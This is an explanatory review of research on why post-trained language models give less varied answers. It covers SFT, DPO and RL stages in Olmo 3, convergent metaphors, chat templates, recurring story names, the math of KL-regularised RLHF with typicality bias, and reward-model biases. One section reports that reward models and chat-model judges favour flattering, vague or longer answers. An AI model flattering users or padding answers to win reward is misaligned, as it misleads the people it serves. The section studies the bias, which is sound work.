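The researchers gave each checkpoint 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics, and collected 16 answers to every prompt. They measured variety in four ways. The lexical measure counts the distinct word sequences in the 16 answers, adjusted for length. The semantic measure is the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The logical measure uses a classifier to judge whether the answers imply or contradict one another. The Vendi score converts the embedding distances into an effective number of different answers, from 1 if all 16 are identical to 16 if they have nothing in common. It uses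 the same embeddings as the semantic measure, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

Semantic variety changed as follows, in percentage points of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

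In the Think lineage, SFT caused nearly all the loss of variety, and DPO even raised variety slightly on three mathematics and programming tasks. The preference stage mattered much more in the Instruct lineage, where the models still had some variety left to lose. Studies that each looked at only one lineage could therefore correctly blame different stages.

The −38 figure for Instruct reflects both a loss and a partial recovery. The Allen Institute started this model's SFT from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of its variety, rather than from the base model. Training on the broader set of examples then restored some of that variety (a median of 40% of what had been lost), so SFT can widen a model's answers as well as narrow them.

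Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the breadth of the data explains the difference, since two related teacher models supply a narrow range of answers to imitate. They say that data composition "co-varies" with the loss of variety and leave direct tests to future work. That caution is warranted because the Instruct model also had an extra round of SFT. The broader data also did not produce a more varied final model, as the two lineages finished within four points of each other.

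RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning need not narrow a model much, but the RL-Zero models also gained much less from training. They answered 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 93% for the final Think model and 80% for Instruct, and a judge model rated their stories no better than the base model's. The loss of variety also depended on the type of reward. RL-Zero kept 99% of the base model's variety when rewarded for following formatting instructions and 88% when rewarded for working code. In the Instruct lineage, the reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety on the school mathematics problems.

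Another possible cause was the Think models' written reasoning, which might have steered every answer towards the same conclusion. The researchers suppressed it by inserting an empty reasoning section before each answer. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on the tasks with checkable answers, but variety did not recover, apart from small increases in stories and instruction-following. The narrowing was therefore in the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

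### More varied words, less varied stories

On story prompts, the Think model's answers varied less in meaning than the base model's, but more in vocabulary. The semantic score fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for the Think model, while the lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Both scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more variety.

These results are consistent because the lexical and semantic scores measure different things. Suppose a model writes 16 stories about an old clockmaker who repairs one last watch. If every story has its own similes and adjectives, the set contains many distinct word sequences, and the lexical score is high. The semantic score is low because the embeddings mostly reflect the shared subject. A base model might write about 16 unrelated things in plainer and more repetitive prose. Base models also tend to get stuck repeating a phrase, particularly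 at low temperatures, so part of the rise in the lexical score may simply come from reducing that repetition.

The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains, was about 6.9 for 16 stories from the base model and about 2.6 for 16 stories from the final Think or Instruct model. The judge model still picked the final models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

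### How much of the loss is wrong answers

A model that makes fewer mistakes will give less varied answers, and the variety lost this way is not worth recovering. On school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model was right in about 8.5 of 16 attempts, and the post-trained models were right in about 15. The base model's different wrong answers had made it look more varied than it was.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured variety among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones, to see how much of the drop remained.

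| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following formatting instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On one set of programming problems, almost all of the "collapse" was an improvement, but on formatting instructions most of it was a real loss of alternatives. The method can't be applied to stories or opinions, because they have no answer key. Some of the variety in the base model's stories was surely incoherence, but it can't be subtracted. On the questions about contested topics, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's semantic variety, but the measures don't show whether any viewpoints disappeared, or which ones.

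### Metaphors that were already there

Measuring how much variety is lost at each stage doesn't explain why particular answers survive. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that a base model already tends towards certain answers, and that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens those tendencies rather than creating them.

Fortier and colleagues first sampled answers to 100 requests from the Artificial Hivemind dataset at each stage of post-training, using Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, an older open family from the Allen Institute. Answers were already alike after SFT. For the smaller Olmo 3, the average similarity between two answers to the same request was 0.79 after SFT, 0.82 after DPO and 0.83 after reinforcement learning. They call the later increases modest, which is fair for Olmo 3 but less so for Tülu 3. In the smaller Tülu model, DPO raised the similarity from 0.71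 to 0.80, removing about a third of the remaining distance between answers. The comparison left out the base models because they don't reliably follow requests. It shows that the answers had converged by the end of SFT, which is consistent with SFT having caused the convergence.

The next experiment tried to teach a model the form of an answer without its content. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples of requests and answers, plus 30 metaphors written in the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 dealt with the test's five topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or contained the comparisons that the model later favoured.

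The model then wrote 100 metaphors for each topic. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow, language to a map and hope to a compass. On average, the most common comparison made up 39% of a topic's metaphors. These comparisons did not come from the fine-tuning examples, so they must have come from the base model.

Fortier and colleagues then added a single metaphor on each topic to the training examples and repeated the test with the same wording. The effect depended on how common the comparison already was:

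- When they added the model's existing favourite, such as a river for time, its average share rose from 39% to 69%.
- When they added its sixth most common comparison, that comparison appeared in only 1% to 12% of the new metaphors.
- When they added comparisons to food, the model did not adopt them. One example described time as a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon, but the model went on calling time a river in 48% of its metaphors.

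The sandwich comparison did take hold when the same example appeared five to seven times in the training set. This weakens the paper's summary claim that fine-tuning data can amplify convergence but not introduce it. More accurately, a model can pick up a familiar comparison from one example but needs several for a strange one. Commercial fine-tuning sets can contain millions of examples, so a phrase could easily appear in them more than seven times. However, nobody has shown how the number of repeats needed changes with the size of the set.

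Even examples that the model never reproduced changed its answers. In a version of the experiment that updated all of the model's weights, the researchers added a comparison of nostalgia to a cupcake. No cupcake comparisons appeared in the results, but the share of photograph comparisons fell by 47 percentage points.

The most direct evidence comes from base models that the researchers had not fine-tuned. A few words in an assistant's style were enough to make their answers as repetitive as an assistant's. With a plain opening ("Here is a metaphor about time"), the Llama 3.1 base model compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same words, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. After the same greeting, the Olmo 3 base model called time a thief in 85% of its metaphors, and Qwen3's did in 76%.

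However, the base model and the fine-tuned model did not always favour the same metaphors. With the greeting, the Llama base model most often compared nostalgia to a time machine, language to a bridge and hope to a light. After the format-only fine-tuning, it most often compared them to a photograph, a map and a compass. Only the river and the shadow came first both times. When the prompt began with three well-known metaphors, 82% of Llama's metaphors for time were rivers, compared with 27% when it began with three less conventional ones. A base model seems to have several likely metaphors for a subject, and the prompt or the fine-tuning data helps determine which it uses most.

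The origin of the base models' favourites is also unclear. The developers of Olmo 3 mixed instruction data into the later part of base training, and recent web text contains a good deal of chatbot writing. "Sure! Happy to help." is typical of chatbots, so it may have cued the base models to imitate earlier chat models. Fortier and colleagues raise a similar possibility for Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge. A preference found in a base model therefore may not have come from human writing.

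### The chat template

Every message to a chatbot is placed inside a chat template, a set of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Chatbot apps hide these markers from users, but they are part of the model's input and appeared in every example during fine-tuning. If an assistant's greeting can narrow a base model's answers, removing the markers might make a chat model's answers more varied.

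Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of chat templates on five models in *The Price of Format*. They gave each model the same instructions twice, once inside its normal template and once as bare text. The bare version produced more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks. On one set of short stories, Llama 3 8B scored 0.38 for semantic variety without the template and 0.19 with it. They also requested a random news item 1,024 times. The bare instruction produced headlines about sport, health, politics and other subjects, while the templated one produced mostly science news.

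Changing the markers increased variety less than removing them. Yun and colleagues replaced the real markers with meaningless ones of the same shape, and in another test used only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both versions gave less varied answers than the bare instruction, so the general layout of a conversation is apparently enough to narrow the answers. Raising the temperature also increased variety less when the template was present than when it was absent.

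Some of the added variety consists of worse answers. In a small Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned themselves, dropping the template cut the score on school mathematics problems from 39% to 24% and the score for following instructions from 31% to 16%. The scores fell because the model had learned to act as an assistant when the template's markers were present. A model fine-tuned without any markers avoided that loss and scored 44% in mathematics. It regained most of the missing variety on longer story prompts but little of it on two sets of short stories.

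This is compatible with the finding by Karouzos and colleagues that the narrowing is in the weights and not in the output format, because the format they removed was the written reasoning, not the template. Both results could hold if training stores a narrow way of answering in the weights and the template triggers it. Comparisons between base and chat models usually change the weights and the template at once, so they can't separate their effects.

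### Elias in the lighthouse

The experiments on metaphors suggest that fine-tuning strengthens whatever is already common. A study of stories tested this on one noticeable habit by tracing it back through the training data.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models. One was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that writes out its reasoning, and the others were smaller commercial models from OpenAI (GPT-5.4-Mini), Google (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5). Each model answered five versions of the request "Write a story" 1,000 times. The researchers extracted the characters' first names, their jobs and the settings, then looked for the smallest group of words that stood out as most common. They ended up with 11:

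- three names (Elias, Mara and Elara)
- seven occupations (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor)
- one place (lighthouse)

At least one of the 11 appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2% and "keeper" in 48.1%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The paper's summary reports little difference between models, but the models used individual words at very different rates. "Lighthouse" was nearly seven times as frequent in Claude's stories as in GPT-5.4-Mini's, and the gaps for names were wider. "Elias" appeared 10,752 times per million words in Gemini's stories and 9 times per million in Claude's. GPT-5.4-Mini favoured "Mara", and Olmo favoured "Elara". *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) found similar repetition in a larger test of 20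 models in four languages. Under ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. The favourite names varied with the model and the language, and turning on a model's reasoning mode didn't change them.

Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of the 11 words in four places. They began with 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021, where "Elias" was about 900 times rarer than in the models' stories. Lighthouses were also rare in amateur fiction on Reddit, appearing in only 235 of 272,600 stories. They then searched Olmo 3's published training data, starting with the web text used for the base model. The words were rare there too, even in the text that a classifier identified as fiction.

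That left the post-training data. It contained 78,958 stories, of which about 3,000 (3.8%) included at least one of the 11 words. The table shows how often some of these words appear per million, with the Olmo model's own stories in the last column.

| Word | Published novels | Fiction in Olmo 3's post-training data | Stories by the Olmo model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 52.7 | 893 |
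| Mara | 3.9 | 21.7 | 85 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 10.0 | 714 |
| mayor | 28 | 27.4 | 272 |
| baker | 20 | 11.9 | 66 |

The names, at least, are much more common in post-training fiction than in novels, but still far less common than in the model's own stories. The lighthouse is nearly twice as common in post-training fiction as in published novels, a small increase compared with how often it appears in the model's stories.

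The share of stories with any of the 11 words rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. This gives only limited reason to suspect the later stages. The count includes every story with a mayor or a baker in it, and the SFT data had the largest number of stories with any of the words (2,092, compared with 548 and 370). For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. DPO learns from the contrast between the preferred and rejected answers, so if both include a lighthouse, the model learns little about whether to include one. The counts don't show whether the rejected stories had fewer lighthouses.

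Most of the stories in the post-training data were nothing like the ones the models write. Many were fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some contained crude humour or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and unsafe material, which would leave the lighthouse keeper as one of the safest options. They leave testing this idea to future work.

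In the lighthouse study, Hamilton and Mimno found stories that could have taught Olmo 3 these words, but they didn't remove those stories and retrain the model to see whether Elara and the lighthouse went away. They had no training data to search for the three commercial models. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe the study as an "end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents.

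### Do the accounts conflict?

Fortier and colleagues trace the convergence to base training, but *The Alignment Tax* (2026) concludes that post-training causes it instead. The paper compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It drew ten answers to each question from each model and grouped those that shared enough pairs of adjacent words. The base model's answers formed an average of 9.3 groups per question, compared with 3.6 for the chat model. All ten answers fell into a single group for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the chat model.

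The measurements are consistent with each other. Fortier and colleagues also got varied answers from base models with plain prompts, and got uniform ones only after adding familiar examples or an assistant's greeting. *The Alignment Tax* shows that post-training makes narrow answers the normal behaviour, but it can't rule out that the base model would have given many of the same answers with a different prompt. It also groups answers by wording, so two base-model answers that made the same point in different words would have counted as different.

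How much post-training adds to the narrowing is still disputed. Evidence from Olmo 3 suggests that it adds a good deal, since different SFT data applied to the same base model produced very different losses of variety. The sandwich example shows that enough training examples can give a model a new favourite, while the river metaphor shows that some favourites need none. Both can happen in one model, and the balance may differ between a metaphor for time that has been used for centuries and a character called Elara, who hardly appears in published novels.

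Neither origin implies that models simply repeat whatever was most frequent in their training data. Fortier and colleagues report from a preliminary analysis that frequency in the base model's training text did not by itself predict which answers would dominate, but they did not analyse those texts directly, so this finding carries little weight. The lighthouse study provides much firmer evidence. "Mayor" was nearly three times as common as "lighthouse" in Olmo 3's post-training fiction, but in the Olmo model's own stories "lighthouse" was about seven times as common as "mayor".

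Frequency may still have some influence. The three names rank in the same order in the post-training fiction as in the Olmo model's stories, with Elara first and Mara last, although three names would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. Something else must have turned a small lead, or no lead at all, into dominance. Preference training may be the cause, since it can amplify small differences in what raters like. Another possible cause is that developers train new models on text written by older ones, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, which would let a common name or setting spread from one company's models to another's.

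Olmo 3's public checkpoints would allow a more direct test than any reported so far. Researchers could ask each checkpoint for a thousand stories and see at which stage of training lighthouses start to appear in them. They would start with the base model, using an assistant's greeting as part of the prompt.

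## Why preference training favours familiar phrasing

If raters slightly prefer familiar wording when two answers are equally good, preference training can make a model choose that wording almost every time. A standard formula for the model RLHF aims to produce gives the size of this effect. The formula assumes perfect training, which no real run achieves, so it predicts the direction of the pressure on a model more reliably than the final result.

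### The objective and its solution

For a prompt *x*, RLHF aims to find the probabilities π that maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y*.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability of the same answer under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it was after SFT.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the answer, and E[…] is the average score over answers that the model in training produces.
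- β sets the weight of the KL penalty.

The penalty itself is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

It is zero when the two models give each answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the old one.

The solution takes only a few steps, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* outlines. Dividing J by −β turns the maximum into a minimum and puts everything inside one sum:

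−J(π) / β = Σ_y π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β))]

This looks like another KL divergence, except that the values π_ref · exp(r / β) don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z(x), makes them a proper distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The expression to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore π*, whose probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r / β) and rescaled.

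DPO aims at the same optimum, so it also has a β. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO training with β set to 0.5 and the SFT model as the reference.

### Adding typicality bias

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the preferences themselves favour familiar text, which it calls typicality bias, and cites four ideas from psychology in support. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and to judge things that come easily to mind as more likely. Text that is easy to process seems truer and better written. People also look less critically at information that fits what they expect. All four ideas come from research older than chatbots, so they make the bias plausible but don't show how large it is when someone compares two chatbot answers.

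To put the bias into the formula, Zhang and colleagues needed a measure of familiarity. They used a base model's log-probability, since a base model has learned which text is common. Leaving out a noise term that cancels later, the reward becomes

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. Substituting this into π* gives

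π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. Among those answers, the model's new probabilities are its old ones raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled. Any positive α makes that power greater than 1, which increases the share of the answers that were already most likely. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, but it applies to whole answers and training builds it into the model's weights.

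Suppose a reference model has three equally good ways to open a reply, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If α is 0.57, the power is 2.14 when β is 0.5 and 6.7 when β is 0.1.

| Phrasing | Reference model | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| B | 30% | 18% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 2% | under 0.001% |

Phrasing A is no better than the others, but at the lower β a user would almost never see anything else. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because the bias is in the preferences it is trained to predict.

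The same process could make rival models give similar answers. Companies train their base models on much the same web text, so those models may share a most likely answer, and sharpening would move each chat model towards it. Zhang and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all telling the same joke when asked for one about coffee.

### How large is α?

The value of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a dataset from Nvidia in which people rated answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. The researchers behind *Verbalized Sampling* took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They then tested whether a base model's probabilities predicted which answer raters had found more helpful. They used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 depends on the difference in reward:

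P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer's chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as the difference in familiarity went from one standard deviation below average to one above. A regression on all 28,283 pairs, which adjusted for differences in correctness, gave slightly lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

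The researchers also checked, in four preference datasets, how often five smaller base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where 50% would be chance, and were lowest for a set of human-rated summaries. GPT-4 supplied the judgments in one of the other datasets, so the tendency to favour more probable answers isn't confined to human raters.

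These results show that raters' choices correlate with familiarity, but not that familiarity caused them. Two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity, completeness or tone. A clear sentence is probably easier for a base model to predict than a muddled one, so part of α may reflect a reasonable preference for better writing.

The fitted value also doesn't apply directly to whole answers. The regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the sum over all the tokens in the answer. For answers of N tokens each, the power becomes 1 + α/(βN). If the three phrasings in the example were each ten tokens long, their shares at a β of 0.1 would be about 72%, 24% and 4%. For answers of a hundred tokens at a β of 0.5, the power would be 1.01, so the shares would hardly change. The table is therefore realistic for a choice between single words,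 but it exaggerates the effect on longer passages unless β is very small.

The formula also assumes that the same model measures familiarity and serves as the reference for the penalty. The regression measured familiarity with a base model, but LLM-jp-4's training used an SFT model as the reference, and that model may already have favoured different phrasing. With two separate models, the optimum would be the SFT model's distribution shifted towards text that is likely under the base model, and the two models could have opposing effects on the same phrase.

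### Collapse as the correct solution

Diversity collapse is often treated as a sign that training went wrong. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that it can be exactly what the objective asks for. They compare two answers under the optimum, where Z(x) cancels:

log[π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

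The gap in reward between two answers is divided by β and then becomes an exponent, so a small gap can make one answer far more likely than the other. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, makes the higher-scoring one more than 10⁴³ times as likely, so the model would in practice give only that answer. In their small simulations, a low β made the trained model settle on the highest-scoring option, while a higher β kept more of the good options but also more of the bad ones.

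A small β also makes the per-token version of α matter again. When β is 0.001, the power for hundred-token answers returns to 6.7, the value that gave phrasing A 99%.

When two answers have the same reward, the second term disappears and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This often happens in training with checkable answers, where every correct solution scores 1. If the reference model produces one valid proof 15 times as often as another, the optimum keeps that 15-to-1 ratio, even with a weaker penalty.

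A less likely answer can catch up only by earning more reward. GX-Chen and colleagues give the condition for a tie. With typicality bias added to that condition, phrasing C in the three-phrasing example, with β at 0.1, would need an advantage in true quality of (α + β) · log 6, or about 1.2, to tie with phrasing A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters with no typicality bias would pick an answer that much better 77% of the time. If the actual raters had no such bias, an advantage of 0.18 would be enough, which corresponds to winning only 54% of comparisons.

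The formula predicts no narrowing among answers with equal rewards unless raters also favour the familiar ones. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests why real models might narrow anyway. With rewards of 1 and 0, the ideal result would keep all the valid answers in their original proportions and drop the invalid ones. A network that writes one token at a time may be unable to represent that distribution, but it can easily learn to produce one valid answer, because it only has to make each next token of that answer very likely. With a small β, training puts so much weight on validity that it pushes the model towards this easier solution. The paper's prediction is qualitative, so it doesn't estimate how much narrowing to expect.

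### How an early lead grows

The optimum is where training would end. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) find a second source of narrowing in how the model gets there. They analyse the first part of the objective, the average reward, which reinforcement learning calls expected return. Each answer contributes its reward multiplied by its current probability to that average, so common answers get larger updates than rare ones.

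They prove this for a simplified model with a separate adjustable score for each possible answer. The advantage *a* of an answer is its reward minus the current average, and *p* is its probability. For any two answers *i* and *j*, the ratio of their probabilities changes over training time *t* as follows:

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 10%, and the remaining 60% of answers are wrong. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.4, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. Weighted by probability, the more common one gets an update of 0.18 and the other 0.06. Both gain probability as the wrong answers lose it, but the more common one gains faster, and its larger share then increases its next update.

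The push weakens as training continues. Once wrong answers are rare, the average reward is close to 1 and neither correct answer has much advantage over it. But by then a small initial lead may have become a large one. In a test on a simple grid with four equally good destinations, a standard reinforcement learning method put most of its probability on one of them, even with an added incentive to explore.

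Sinha and colleagues argue that training a model to maximise expected return inevitably collapses the variety of its answers, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues find that equally good answers keep their original ratio. The results differ because of the KL penalty, which makes the optimum restore the reference model's proportions among equally good answers. A weak penalty, however, may correct an imbalance too slowly to matter. The simplified analysis also ignores the fact that a language model shares its weights among all its answers. Neither result assumes biased raters, so reinforcement learning could narrow a model's answers even if every preference were fair.

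### Length, lists, flattery and vagueness

Sharpening explains why a model repeats itself, but not why it repeats bullet points or praise for the user's question in particular. Those habits are easier to trace to particular biases in the reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features common in chatbot answers: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

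For each feature, the researchers collected 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature. The flattering version of a reply about the benefits of exercise began "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" A second rewrite then removed the feature, so both versions in a pair had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models.

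The reward models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1%. Across all five features, their scores conflicted with the human majority's preference 39.4% of the time. Conflicts were most common for jargon and vagueness, occurring in more than half of the pairs. A vague answer makes many general claims and no specific ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters seldom penalise general claims because they are hard to prove wrong.

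For lists, by contrast, the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs, so a chat model that puts everything in bullet points may be giving raters what they like. Raters might still tire of lists after a month of daily use, which a single side-by-side comparison can't show.

The reward models favoured the flattering version about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time. General chat models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with a chat model could therefore end up with a more flattering assistant.

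Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these biases in the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models had apparently learned to treat features that were only slightly more common in preferred answers as signs of quality. After further training on examples in which the exaggerated answer was rejected, the models' overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, although disagreement over flattery rose slightly. The overall drop supports the view that the training data were partly responsible.

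Correcting one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) finds that reward models still tend to score longer answers higher regardless of quality, and warns that penalising length can push models towards flattery or a confident tone instead. The Allen Institute controlled for length in the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct. Ettinger and colleagues report that this lowered the model's benchmark scores after DPO but led to a better model after reinforcement learning.

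Some reward models also respond to the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that this can push RLHF towards "familiar" phrasing instead of better answers, especially when the reward model and the chat model share a base model. In that case, "familiar" would mean typical of one model family rather than of human writing.

Model judges can also introduce typicality bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier research which found that judges seemed to prefer their own writing because they preferred any text they found easy to predict. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes its preferences as a judge. Judge bias matters for models such as Olmo 3 Instruct, whose preference pairs came partly from a GPT judge and partly from a heuristic. Zhang and colleagues' psychological explanation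 of human raters' bias can't apply directly to those pairs, but a judge model could have a similar bias for other reasons.

### The case of "delve"

"Delve" is the most familiar example of a chatbot word, and people have often blamed raters for it. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched a collection of regional varieties of English and found no support for the popular theory that the word was common in the English of Nigerian raters. They identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscores", that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020. ChatGPT used these words far more often than any of the likely sources of training text that they checked.

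They then asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with several of the words and one with none. The 607 relevant ratings left after exclusions showed no significant preference overall. But participants preferred the version without the words when the other had "delve" in its first sentence. Juzek and Ward suspect that people were already wary of the word because of its reputation. If so, the experiment came too late to show what raters thought of "delve" when OpenAI trained ChatGPT.

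A second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B by having each continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base version to 124.9 in the chat version, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. Juzek and Ward then selected 30 pairs of abstracts written by the chat version. One abstract in each pair had many of the words that had increased, and the other had few. They recruited 400 raters, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workforce that companies often hire for this kind of work.

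The version with more of these words won 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. A preference of this size would matter if it were real. In the Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1, which would make the favoured version 2.6 times as likely at a β of 0.1 and nearly 15,000 times as likely at a β of 0.01.

The evidence for the preference is weaker than the paper suggests. The main test treats the ratings as independent, although each participant gave many of them. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, and gives the same estimate of 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The paper reports this as highly significant, but the test compares the figure with zero instead of 50%, which would mean no preference. The 2.4-point difference from 50% could easily be due to chance.

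The researchers had also removed every abstract containing "delve" and other notorious words, so neither experiment showed that raters like "delve". The result was reversed for pairs in which the wordier version used "nuanced", and raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time.

Typicality bias does not readily explain these words either. Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 makes common options more common and rare ones rarer, and "nuanced" was very rare in the base version's output. Raters might have liked such words because they sounded learned, which would be a different bias. Rushed raters might also have used them as a quick sign of quality, as Juzek and Ward suggest. The overuse could also come from supervised fine-tuning. The chat version of Llama had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so comparing it with the base version can't separate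 their effects. Juzek and Ward set this possibility aside because they knew of no evidence that instruction tuning causes overuse.

### What the account does not explain

The biggest difficulty for this account is that, in the Olmo 3 Think models that Karouzos and colleagues tested, SFT had removed most of the base model's variety before any preference training began. The account fits the Instruct models better, since DPO removed much more of their variety. It also can't directly explain text-davinci-002, whose answers collapsed to a narrow range without any RLHF of its own.

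*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that SFT can leave a model's answers either less or more varied than the data it is meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset. Much of Olmo 3's SFT data came from other chat models, and preference training had probably shaped some of them. A new model could therefore pick up typicality bias by imitating such models, before its developers had collected any preference data. None of these studies measured how much of the narrowing comes from this imitation.

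The formula also can't easily explain favourites that were rare to begin with. "Elara", for example, would have become a common name for heroines only if an earlier stage of training had first made it likely, or if raters liked it for some other reason. The formula can more easily explain how a river becomes the usual metaphor for time, because the river was already likely.

One of its predictions also failed in Kirk and colleagues' experiment with a summarisation model, where a heavier KL penalty reduced variety instead of preserving it.

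## Why the tone is even

Preference training can make a model favour a phrase that nobody chose, but developers partly choose the model's tone by writing down how they want it to sound and training it to match. Researchers need a measurable definition of evenness before they can work out how much of it is a fault.

### Measuring a flat tone

Software can score the emotion in a text. The simplest programs look up each word in a list that people have rated as positive or negative, while others use a trained classifier to estimate the strength of particular emotions. Suppose each reply gets a score *e*, and *s* is the situation the user describes. The variance of the scores then has two parts:

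Var(e) = Var_s(E[e | s]) + E_s[Var(e | s)]

Tone can vary in two ways. The average tone can change from one situation to the next, and replies to the same situation can differ from each other. A friend who is sombre about a death and brisk about a broken printer varies a lot in the first way, but a chatbot that responds to both with the same mild friendliness does not, however much its individual replies vary.

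People who call a tone flat may also mean that its emotions are weak throughout, or that it stays neutral or mildly positive. Most comparisons of model and human text report averages, which can show that models are more cheerful than people but not whether models adjust their tone less to the situation.

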